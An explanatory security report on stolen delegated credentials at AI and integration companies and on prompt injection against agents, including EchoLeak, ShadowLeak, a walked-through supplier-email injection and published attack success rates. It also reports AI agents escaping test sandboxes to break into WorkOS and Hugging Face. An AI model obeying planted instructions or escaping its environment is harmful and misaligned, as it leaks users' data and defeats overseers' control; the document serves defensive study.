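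The sample also covers only one collection from machines that were already infected, so it doesn't indicate how many AI users have lost a session. Okta sells products that protect against this kind of theft. The findings still show that ordinary infostealers steal AI sessions along with other data, without anyone breaching an AI provider.

Even an expired token can be useful to criminals. Okta's researchers found readable personal information, such as a name, phone number or email address, in nearly 8,000 (17.7%) of the JSON web tokens. Jeremy Kirk, Okta's director of threat intelligence, points out that this information doesn't expire and links a named person to a particular service, which can make a phishing message more convincing.

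Stolen API keys, the secrets that programs use to send requests to a service, are a separate risk. A thief with someone else's key can run an AI model at the owner's expense or sell that access to others. A stolen session can do more harm on an agent platform because it also lets the thief use the owner's agent.

Some defences still work after a session is stolen. A company can accept connections only from approved network addresses. Google has also added support to Chrome for Device Bound Session Credentials, which tie session cookies to the user's device, though the website has to support the feature too.

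### The sales tool at WorkOS

WorkOS sells login and user-management software that other companies build into their products. It also offers sign-in for MCP servers and connections to outside services for AI agents. On 30 October 2026 an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a system that held customer records, and WorkOS traced the requests to an internal tool for its sales and customer-facing teams.

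WorkOS's first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), attributed the activity to an AI-assisted hacking framework and cited three security companies' reports on attackers' growing use of AI agents. A security researcher then contacted the company and accepted responsibility. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the researcher had been running cybersecurity benchmarks with a framework called ARTEX when the agent escaped its isolated test environment and unintentionally reached WorkOS. WorkOS and an independent forensics firm found that the researcher's request details and timestamps matched the company's logs.

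In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three earlier incidents in which Claude models had hacked real organisations during its own tests (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

The WorkOS tool gathered information from the company's sales database, support system and customer communications. It still ran on an old platform for internal tools, although WorkOS had already moved most of its tools to a newer one with stronger standard protections. Microsoft handled its consumer signing keys similarly, automating key rotation in one system and leaving the older one for later.

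WorkOS identified four gaps:

1. The tool should have been reachable only from inside the company, but overly broad access settings exposed its API, the interface through which other programs send it requests, to the internet.
2. The API accepted a weak credential meant for developers testing on their own machines. WorkOS's controls did not stop the credential from reaching the live tool, and it was predictable enough for the agent to get in.
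3. The tool didn't limit how quickly anyone could request records, so the agent could copy them in bulk on 30 October.
4. Monitoring missed the agent's earlier visits, which began by 25 October.

Blocking the agent from reaching the tool would have kept it out, and so would requiring a strong credential. A limit on requests would only have reduced the number of records the agent took or slowed it down enough for someone to notice.

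The agent obtained names, email addresses, phone numbers and job titles of people at customer companies, along with records of WorkOS's dealings with those companies, how they used its products and whether their connections were working properly. It also obtained summaries and excerpts of sales calls, support discussions and customer Slack conversations, some of which included the email addresses of customers' own users.

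WorkOS found no evidence that the agent had reached its production services or the application data in them. The forensics firm agreed that the incident affected only data in the sales and support systems. The categories of exposed data do not include passwords, login tokens or signing keys. WorkOS revoked or replaced the credentials for the services connected to the tool. WorkOS has only the researcher's word that the copied data no longer exists.

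The two WorkOS bulletins name no customers, so they don't show which AI companies use WorkOS for sign-in or whether the agent copied records about any of them. If it did, the main risk to those companies would be phishing. WorkOS warned that someone with details of an earlier support conversation could make a fraudulent request look genuine.

The WorkOS tool was easier to get into than Okta's support system, since an agent did so by accident with a guessable credential. The known damage was smaller, though, because the WorkOS records described customers' accounts, while some of the Okta files could be used to access customers' accounts. In these two cases, the damage depended more on what the tool contained than on how well the company protected it.

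### Anthropic's business software

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The Washington Post broke the story after reviewing a draft of Cathedral's report. Four former employees of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier. Chowdhary reports that Cathedral worked within Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outsiders test Anthropic's systems and report weaknesses.

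The agents exploited flaws in Anthropic's third-party software for administration, sales, human resources and IT, rather than attacking Claude itself. Cathedral says they reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages, including some about Anthropic's most advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. According to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), this access included business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records. Anthropic denied that the agents had reached Claude users' conversations, source code or model weights. In *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), a spokesperson said that monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported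 it, and that Anthropic had cut off access the same day. The company had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

The two companies disagree about how to judge the test. Anthropic said Cathedral had spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the business tools. This could fit Cathedral's 12-hour figure if Cathedral started counting when its agents turned to the tools. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all its testing, and of overstating the danger to national security. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible.

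Each company has an interest in its version. Cathedral sells AI-driven security, mainly for military use, and investors value it at $1.4 billion, while Anthropic has customers to reassure. The safest conclusion is the one both accept, that outsiders entered some of Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software. Neither has named the vendors or described the flaws, so the public can't tell whether the vendors wrote faulty software or Anthropic set it up badly, which would require different remedies.

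The published statements also do not mention the delegated credentials that Claude's connectors use. Neither company has suggested that Cathedral's agents reached those credentials, but Anthropic's denial, as the press reported it, covered only conversations, source code and weights.

Yildirim mentions another recent test, in which outside researchers found software flaws that exposed several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. Such flaws threaten people who use agents more directly, because they expose the services those people have connected.

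### What support and sales tools contain

Companies tend to protect the product itself most strongly and give less attention to support and sales tools, although support staff need to see many customers' accounts and solve problems quickly. WorkOS said its tool lacked the standard safeguards of its newer platform. At Okta, an employee's browser could save the password to a shared account with access to customers' files. Microsoft's leading explanation for the theft of its 2016 signing key also involves a less protected system, a debugging environment. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic because nobody has publicly described its suppliers' security.

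Separating such tools from production helps only if the tools don't contain credentials for production. Okta's support system was separate, but customers had uploaded recordings containing session tokens for production, so the intruder didn't have to break into production from the support system.

An agent platform could make the same mistake with its own diagnostic records. Suppose Ana complains that her agent can't find the message from her landlord. A support engineer would want to see what she typed, what the model sent to the connector and what the mail provider returned. That record may contain private email from Ana and from people who have never used the platform. If the connector's software also logs full requests, the record includes the access token, and anyone who can open the support case can read her mailbox until the token expires.

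Recording the request that renews her access would be worse, because it contains the refresh token and usually the platform's own secret, which are all a thief needs for lasting access. Even if the platform encrypted its main store of credentials, it could still leave copies in its debugging logs.

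## Stolen delegated credentials at integration and agent companies

In August 2025 attackers used tokens stolen from Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of many other companies. Businesses keep their sales contacts, contracts and support cases in Salesforce. The tokens came from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent. Customers had connected Drift to Salesforce through OAuth, much as Ana connected her mailbox to an agent, and Drift kept the resulting tokens. Similar thefts followed in 2026 at Klue, Context.ai and several hosting companies. These thefts are the closest precedents for a break-in at an AI agent platform, because each company held working credentials for many customers in one place.

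### Salesloft Drift

The intruders entered Salesloft through its GitHub account, which they had access to from March to June 2025, according to a Salesloft statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025). They downloaded code, added a guest user, set up automated workflows and explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. CyberScoop reported that they then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and obtained customers' OAuth tokens. Salesloft did not explain how they got into the GitHub account.

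Between 8 and 18 August the attackers exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the attackers mainly wanted more credentials. They searched the exported data for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage and analysis service.

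Salesforce records can contain such secrets because people sometimes paste them into support requests, just as Okta's customers uploaded recordings that contained working sessions. A key found this way could open a system that had never been connected to Drift. Google therefore advised Drift's customers to search their Salesforce records for secrets and replace any they found. Larsen and colleagues do not report how many further systems the attackers entered.

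Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, but by early September only 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them. The true total probably lies between the two, because the larger number may include companies whose tokens the attackers never used, and the smaller one leaves out affected companies that kept silent.

Google at first described the campaign as an attack on Salesforce data, but on 28 August it warned customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, which connects to customers' mailboxes, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only the accounts that someone had connected to Drift, not others at the same company.

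A customer's exposure depended on what it had connected to Drift. Elastic, a search software company, found that its Salesforce account was untouched but that one mailbox had been exposed to the attackers through Drift Email. Nobody had notified Elastic, which investigated because it knew it used Drift. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift but had never linked it directly to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data.

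### Klue

Klue compiles information about its customers' competitors and delivers it to the customers' sales staff inside Salesforce and other tools. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), on 11 June 2026 an attacker used a previously compromised GitHub access token to add code to the service that runs Klue's integrations. The code collected the credentials that Klue held for customers' other services, including Salesforce access and refresh tokens.

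Huntress (2026), a security company and one of the victims, reports that the attacker seems to have started with a credential that Klue had created for a prototype integration. Klue later abandoned the prototype, but the credential still worked. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, describes a compromised service account in its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026). The two reports may be describing the GitHub token in different ways, or they may refer to more than one credential.

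Encrypting the stored tokens would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker's code ran inside the program that has to use them in readable form. An agent platform's connectors also have to use tokens in readable form, so they are vulnerable to the same attack.

Klue's customers had connected it to at least nine outside services, including Slack, Google Drive, Zoom and SharePoint. Most of the thefts that victims have described involved Salesforce, and some involved Gong, which records and analyses sales calls. Huntress found that the attacker took customer and partner data from its Salesforce account but accessed only information about Huntress employees in Gong. Gong's *Klue Security Incident* (2026) reports no direct impact on call recordings or transcripts.

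*Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reported that at least five cybersecurity companies had confirmed by 22 June that they were affected. FINRA lists more than a dozen confirmed victims, including the password manager LastPass, the security companies Tanium and Snyk, and BeyondTrust, which had already had a session stolen in the 2023 Okta breach. An unverified claim that circulated after the attack named nearly 200 companies.

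The victims' security products could do little, because the theft took place at Klue and the attacker used the tokens at Salesforce. The limits on the tokens did help. LastPass reports that the attacker obtained business contacts, sales data and support cases, but did not reach its products or its customers' password vaults. Huntress describes a similar loss, and its sales data later appeared on the website of Icarus, the group behind the extortion. Many of the published files contained only routine system records, and Huntress thinks the group exported everything it could reach without checking its value.

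### Why Salesforce accepted the stolen tokens

Salesforce could not distinguish a request sent with a stolen token from one sent by Drift or Klue. Salesforce had issued the token to an application the customer had approved. The token was still valid, and its scopes allowed the application to read the records. According to Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026), the attacker's activity appeared in Salesforce's logs under the name of the approved application, Klue Battlecards.

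The customers' login defences did not help either, because the attackers did not have to log in. According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), tokens of this kind keep working after the user changes their password, and companies rarely review an application after approving it.

The attackers behaved differently from the real applications. In the Drift campaign, some requests came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. In the Klue case, Datadog saw queries spread across many kinds of records, and a burst of errors when the attacker's scripts requested tables that were too large or that the integration had no permission to read. Klue's own software would have had little reason to make such requests.

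Customers had to find these signs in their logs. The signs would be harder to spot with an AI agent, because its requests change with what its users want, while a sales integration requests much the same data every day.

A bound token would have stopped a thief who had copied only the token. It would have helped less at Klue, where the attacker could run commands on the company's servers and could have sent the queries from there.

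Google stressed in its Drift report that nobody had exploited a flaw in Salesforce's core platform or broken into Google Workspace, and Gong said the same about its own systems after the Klue breach. The evidence supports all three statements. OAuth worked as designed, and the weakness was in how the token holders protected their tokens.

Some integrations don't need a separate token for each customer. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes an attack through Qubole, a data-processing service. Its customers had created roles (sets of permissions that someone else can take on) in their own AWS accounts and set those roles to trust Qubole's AWS account. Between 14 and 26 October 2026, an attacker with credentials from Qubole's account took on such roles at several customers, read stored data, collected secrets and tested the credentials found there. A thief with the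 vendor's credentials can therefore get into customers' accounts without finding a store of their tokens.

### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

The chain of breaches that began at Context.ai in early 2026 is the most useful of these cases for an AI agent platform because the stolen tokens belonged to users of an agent product. Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. Its AI agents helped people build presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could also let them act in other applications.

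The attack probably started on a Context.ai employee's computer. The Record reports that several security companies traced it to an infostealer infection on 17 February 2026, and that one of them, Hudson Rock, found signs that the employee had been searching for ways to cheat in the game Roblox. According to Trend Micro, the stolen credentials let the attacker into Context.ai's AWS environment. Context.ai confirms the AWS intrusion in its *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), but doesn't mention the infected computer.

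The attacker likely copied the OAuth tokens of some of the suite's users from the AWS environment. At least one token belonged to an employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for developers. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but the employee had signed up with a Vercel work account and chosen "Allow All" on the consent screen. Vercel's Google Workspace settings appear to have permitted such a broad grant.

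Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker used this access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account and, through that, their Vercel account. Vercel has not published how the attacker got from one account to the other. Trend Micro suggests the route may have been the company's single sign-on, passwords found in mail or shared files, or another tool connected to the Google account.

The attacker used the employee's Vercel account to get into Vercel's internal systems and read some customers' environment variables. These are settings that a hosting platform passes to a customer's program when it runs, and they often hold database passwords and keys to other services. Vercel stored them encrypted, but its systems could decrypt any variable that the developer hadn't marked as "sensitive". Developers had to mark each variable individually, and the attacker seems to have read only unmarked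 ones.

The exposed variables could in turn give access to other companies' services. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 variables. One Vercel customer said that OpenAI warned him on 10 April about a leaked key he had stored only at Vercel. This single account doesn't prove that the attacker used the key, but it is consistent with the rest of the attack chain.

At every step, Context.ai, Vercel or Vercel's customers could have stopped the attacker:

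| What the attacker did | Control that would have stopped it | Who could have applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Entered Context.ai's AWS environment with credentials from an infected computer | Logins and sessions that work only on computers the company manages | Context.ai |
| Obtained users' OAuth tokens there | A token store that an intruder in that environment could not decrypt | Context.ai |
| Used an employee's token in Vercel's Google Workspace | A rule that blocks applications until an administrator approves them | Vercel |
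| Moved from the employee's Google account to the employee's Vercel account | Probably a separate hardware-key check at the Vercel login | Vercel |
| Read customers' variables from inside Vercel | Treating every variable as sensitive unless the developer chooses otherwise | Vercel |
| Could use the keys in those variables at other services | Short-lived credentials in place of stored keys | Vercel's customers |

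The judgement on the Vercel login is the least certain, because it depends on how the attacker got in. A hardware-key check would stop someone who had only the Google account, but not someone who came in through a tool with its own access to Vercel. Protecting the token store also has limits, because an intruder who controlled the program that used the tokens, as at Klue, could still have read them.

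The administrator approval rule looks like the best tradeoff for Vercel. It would have stopped the "Allow All" grant from taking effect, though employees would have to wait for a review before trying a new AI tool. It would also have protected only Vercel, which warned that the breach could have affected hundreds of users of Context.ai's tool across many organisations. Context.ai could have protected all of them by keeping the tokens safe.

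Changing the default for variables would also have limited the damage from other kinds of break-in at Vercel, because the protection doesn't depend on how an intruder gets in. Vercel has since announced stronger defaults for managing variables.

Vercel first reported that the attacker had compromised variables belonging to a limited subset of its customers, and later found a small number of other compromised accounts. It has not published totals. The affected customers had no dealings with Context.ai and no way to know that a Vercel employee had connected an AI agent to a work account.

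### Credentials that outlived their purpose

Context.ai was moving away from the product that held the tokens when they were stolen. It now makes software that companies run on their own systems, and in its statement it calls the consumer systems "legacy". When it discovered the intrusion in March, it closed the AWS environment to finish retiring the product.

Retiring a product does not cancel the permissions that users gave it. Google receives no notice when Context.ai stops developing its office suite. Users who tried the suite once in 2025 and forgot about it may never have opened the Google settings page for withdrawing permission. While the suite still ran for anyone, its servers also needed the tokens.

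Closing the servers doesn't cancel the tokens, and Context.ai found in April that the attacker had taken the tokens before the shutdown. Deleting a token store can make recovery harder, because a company often needs the tokens themselves to cancel them one by one. It is safer to cancel the tokens and confirm that they no longer work before deleting the store.

Companies also left internal credentials active. Klue abandoned a prototype but didn't revoke its credential. According to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, LiteLLM noticed in May 2026 that its master key had leaked, but it removed only the exposed file and didn't revoke the key. Attackers used the key to enter an internal tool for running AI agents, where they found a GitHub token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories. This access let them publish a malicious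 package, which users downloaded about 49,000 times. An agent tool with narrower access to GitHub would have exposed fewer repositories.

Test systems can also expose credentials. Defang (2026), whose software deploys customers' applications to the cloud, had a GitHub application that it used only for development and testing. The application was installed on only two of Defang's own repositories but had more permissions than it needed. On 12 November an attacker used those permissions to run code in Defang's build system, which had access to the company's production credentials. The attacker copied credentials, some of which would also have worked against the code repositories and cloud accounts of customers who had installed Defang's main GitHub application. Defang has replaced the copied credentials and asked those customers to check their own accounts.

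Secureworks avoided the Drift campaign because it had already removed Drift. According to Sophos, its parent company, Secureworks decommissioned the chat agent and all the associated integrations in April 2025, four months before the attackers began using stolen tokens. Klue did not remove the connections for its prototype.

### AI provider keys and the breaches of October 2026

Platforms for building AI software also store their customers' API keys for paid AI models. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, counted at least nine such platforms that disclosed incidents in October 2026. They found no single flaw or supplier common to the attacks, but the public reports all described attackers looking for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models.

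OpenCode makes an AI programming tool and an optional hosted service, Console, which lets a team save its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key so that members can use the models without seeing the key. On the night of 16 October, an intruder reached an old system at OpenCode and may have exposed keys belonging to 1.4% of Console's users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). OpenCode has not said how many people that is, what the old system was, or how the intruder reached it. Users of its desktop and command-line programs were safe if they had kept their keys only on their own machines.

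Deleting a key from Console has no effect on a thief's copy, which works until the provider cancels it. A spending limit set in Console doesn't help either, because the thief sends requests straight to the provider. Several users reported charges they did not recognise, from $168 on one account to $1,700 in total. OpenCode has said only that the keys may have been exposed, and has not confirmed that anyone copied or used them.

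The hosting company Railway has given the fullest account of an October breach. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker exploited an unknown flaw in the machines that build customers' applications and obtained a credential belonging to the build servers. Railway had meant the credential only for finishing builds, such as storing the completed software. But an internal system that scheduled the work also accepted it, much as Exchange in 2023 accepted a genuine credential for a use its owner had never intended. The attacker used the scheduling system to read records of other customers' builds, including some of their variables.

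The attacker then copied Railway's source code, which made it easier to find further weaknesses, and eventually decrypted variables for at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway believes the attacker wanted AI provider keys to sell to people who collect a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model, a practice called distillation.

Railway's build records also contained GitHub tokens, which could have given the attacker access to customers' code. Each token was read-only and covered a single repository, so it gave much narrower access than the "Allow All" grant at Vercel. Railway has found no indication that the attacker downloaded any customer's repository. A thief can do little with one such token, but someone who can read thousands of build records might still collect many of them.

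Much less is public about Northflank and Trigger.dev. Northflank, another hosting platform, told customers on 30 October to assume that the attackers had decrypted all their environment variables. According to KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026), a German report, the warning covered every kind of secret that customers store there. Northflank also passed on users' reports that strangers had used their AI keys. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) noted on 1 November that the company had not disclosed how the attackers got in or how many customers they affected. Telling customers to replace everything was sensible while Northflank didn't know the extent of the theft, but it doesn't show that the attackers took every secret.

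Trigger.dev runs background tasks and AI agents for developers. In the company's announcement, *Security Disclosure*, chief technology officer Allam (2026) reports that an attacker gained access to the environment variables of a subset of organisations. Trigger.dev blocked the exploit and emailed the owners of the affected accounts. Allam does not say how many organisations were affected or what the flaw was.

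Read and McCarthy followed two stolen keys that they traced to a breach at one of the platforms. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone sent a single test request with each key, as part of a one-minute sweep across several organisations. For the next few days each key received between 14 and 120 requests a day, apparently to confirm that it still worked. Heavy use followed, including about 800,000 requests made with one key in thirty hours to AI models on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running them. Until the theft, most of that key's traffic had come from the breached platform's servers. The attacker's requests came from a home internet connection and a commercial hosting company, but about 90% of them succeeded because the key was valid and its permissions covered the models.

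## Agents misled into misusing valid credentials

The attackers in the Drift, Klue and Context.ai breaches needed copies of their victims' tokens. But an attacker who can put text in front of an AI agent may be able to make it use its own valid token for their benefit, while the token stays in the platform's storage. Identity providers have no close equivalent of this failure, because the software that checks passwords and signs tokens doesn't follow instructions written in the documents its users receive.

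Security researchers call the method prompt injection. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report published with the model), an attacker hides an instruction in content that an agent will process during a task. This works because a language model receives both the user's request and the retrieved content as text. A database program can separate commands from data by enforcing a strict format, but Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that ordinary language has no such format.

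### How a document can redirect an agent

Suppose Ana's company is choosing a supplier, and she asks her agent to read the proposals in her mailbox and reply to each one with questions. One supplier has added a sentence to its proposal, telling any AI that reads it to include the competitors' prices in its reply. If the attack works, it goes like this:

1. The connector fetches the proposal with Ana's access token.
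2. The platform passes the document to the model together with Ana's request.
3. The model treats the supplier's sentence as part of the job and produces an instruction to search the mailbox for competing offers.
4. The connector runs the search with the same token.
5. The model writes a reply that contains the competitors' prices, and the connector sends it.

Ana had allowed the agent to read and send mail, so every request stayed within the scopes she granted. The mail provider's log shows an approved application reading and sending messages, as Ana asked. Only the text of the reply is wrong, and Ana wouldn't notice unless she read it. Cancelling her token would stop the leak by stopping the agent, and a replacement token would carry the same risk.

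The leak required hostile text, private data and a way to send the data out. An agent that could read mail but not send it would have found the competitors' prices and shown them only to Ana. Real assistants, though, have also leaked data through less obvious routes than sent email.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The computer scientist Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write to certain system files, including the billing file. A user who had no right to change the billing file told the compiler to write some of its output there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

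Connector software can have this fault even when no language model is involved. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes a proxy server that connects agents to an outside service and uses a single identity there for all users. Once Ana has approved the proxy, the service stores her approval, and an attacker may be able to use it to gain access she never agreed to. GitLab's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) records a confused deputy flaw in FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers.

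Programmers can fix such a proxy by making it ask for Ana's consent separately for each application that uses it. Prompt injection has no equally definite fix. In the supplier example, the instruction to search for competing offers came from the right model, during a task that Ana had started, and the connector could not tell which sentence had prompted it. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text so that the model treats it only as information. This should help, but it depends on the model following the marking, and the attacker is trying to influence the model's judgement.

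In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without an outsider misleading them. They also entered four accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports no effect on customer data, but a platform should still include its own agents in its threat model, as should anyone who runs an agent like the one that reached WorkOS by accident.

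### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, can read the email and files that its user can open. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that allowed a single email from outside an organisation to make Copilot leak confidential information.

The email sat in the recipient's mailbox until the recipient asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email as relevant background. Copilot then followed the instructions in the email and put sensitive details into its answer, in a form that made the user's software send them to an outside server when it displayed the answer, without the user clicking on anything. The attacker could reach whatever Copilot could retrieve for that user, including internal files unrelated to the email.

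Microsoft had anticipated this kind of attack and used a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a rule that limited which websites the answer window could contact. Aim's researchers found a way past all three. Designers can learn the most from the failure of the website rule. It permitted certain Microsoft services, and one of them could forward data to an address the attacker chose. Data could therefore get out even though Copilot couldn't send email on its own.

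Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said it knew of no exploitation against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, in the sense that it targeted a real product. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

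Among its changes, Microsoft removed some kinds of link and image from outside content. Reddy and Gujral also mention reports of an option to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. Removing links blocks one way for data to leak. Keeping outside messages away from the model deals with the cause, but it also stops Copilot from summarising mail from customers and suppliers, which is much of what people want from it.

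*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a related attack demonstration, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that carries out long research tasks. Researchers at the security company Radware connected the agent to a Gmail account and sent the account an email containing instructions hidden from human readers. The agent searched the inbox for sensitive data and delivered it to the attacker by visiting a web address, using the browsing ability it needed for research. The attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. Radware said in September 2025 that OpenAI had fixed the flaw.

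ShadowLeak would have been harder for an employer to notice than a theft from a laptop. The agent made its web requests from OpenAI's servers, so they might have left no trace in the user's browser or in the monitoring software on the company's computers.

### The login flaw in the MCP Python library

A hostile service can also trick an agent's connectors, which are ordinary code, into sending credentials to the wrong place. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports such a flaw in the official Python library for building MCP software. In this case, the library itself sends the credentials outside the application.

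When an application needs to log in through an MCP server, it gets the address of the login service from that server. The affected versions of the library did not always check this address, so a malicious server could direct the application to a login service that the attacker controlled. The library would then send that service the application's secret, the one-time code from the user's sign-in, and a further proof that normally makes a stolen code useless. With these, the attacker could request a valid access token from the real service. The security firm Cycode, which reported the flaw, demonstrated the attack in a test and found that the token carried every permission the application had been granted.

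The affected versions of the official MCP library did not check the login service, and each application built on them inherited the omission. Developers who assumed that the library made this check repeated the mistake Microsoft's mail developers made with Exchange.

Those applications were at risk only if they held credentials for a real login service and connected over the web to an MCP server that their owners did not fully control. A platform that lets users add connectors they choose could easily meet both conditions. The maintainers rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for software that logs in without a person present, and 6.5 where a person has to approve the sign-in. That approval gives little protection because the person sees the real login page.

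The maintainers fixed the flaw in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. For software that logs in without a person, upgrading has no effect until the developer also specifies which login service the credentials belong to. Version 1.30.0 warns about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default. Developers also have to clear the login registrations that older versions saved, and anyone whose application may have connected to an untrusted server should replace the application's secret and revoke its tokens. Microsoft could fix Copilot for all its customers at once, whereas the MCP fix depends on each developer hearing about it and completing several steps.

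The Model Context Protocol's draft specification now describes a check that a sign-in response came from the login service the application recorded at the start. The check protects users only if their login service includes its own name in the response. The protocol's Python library has had other faults of this kind. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* lists one from 2026, in which the library followed redirects to other websites and could send them an API key.

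### How often prompt injection succeeds

AI companies now publish success rates for prompt injection, and many of the figures come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the company's public competition, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

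Gray Swan then built a benchmark from the competition's attacks, choosing those that worked against several models. The scenarios cover coding, the use of connected tools, and computer use, in which the model operates a screen as a person would. The attacks aim at serious harms such as stealing data or making payments. The published figures are estimates of the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, and between 24% and 53% for most of the models from other companies in its comparison.

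Fable 5.1's result was 4.1% for operating a screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for connected tools. Ana's mail agent works through a connector, so it falls in the safest of these settings for this model. The riskiest setting, operating a screen, includes agents that sign in to websites with a stored password and click through their pages.

A fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt. Anthropic therefore also reports tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Shade practises on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then makes 200 attempts at each one. For browsing, Anthropic used attacks that professional testers developed against an older Claude model, with ten attempts each. The safeguards in the table are mainly probes, which inspect incoming content for planted instructions before the model acts on it. In the browsing test,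 Anthropic also used a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts without safeguards | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios breached at least once with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
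| Browsing | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Anthropic regards the stronger coding test as a stress test, since a real attacker would not know the target so well or get 200 unnoticed attempts. But in the test, a safeguard against people who misuse the model made its ordinary users easier to attack. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1. About 64% of the requests in the test went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was among them. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

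Comparisons between companies need care. Gray Swan tested Claude without protections specific to prompt injection and Astra with its safeguards on, so safeguards probably don't explain the gap between 1.0% and 8.5%, but the two companies' sets of attacks also differed slightly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a newer Gray Swan test that replays 85 real agent sessions with an attack inserted. It warns against using this test to compare models, because the attacker trained against Claude and a session recorded with one model may play out oddly with another.

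Attacks succeeded much less often in OpenAI's own test than in the benchmark. Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. This result may overstate Astra's resistance, because the attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra. Human testers are not a sufficient check either. In an earlier experiment against GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in only 13%.

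These models improve quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November. In February, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 as it operated a screen succeeded 17.8% of the time, and VentureBeat reported that the success rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards.

A low success rate gives less protection against an attacker who can target many people. Anthropic notes that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If 100,000 agents read a hostile email and 0.1% obey it, which is Fable 5.1's benchmark rate for a single attempt, the attack succeeds against about 100 people. Real rates could be lower, since mail filters stop some messages, or higher, if the attacker finds a method the benchmark doesn't include.

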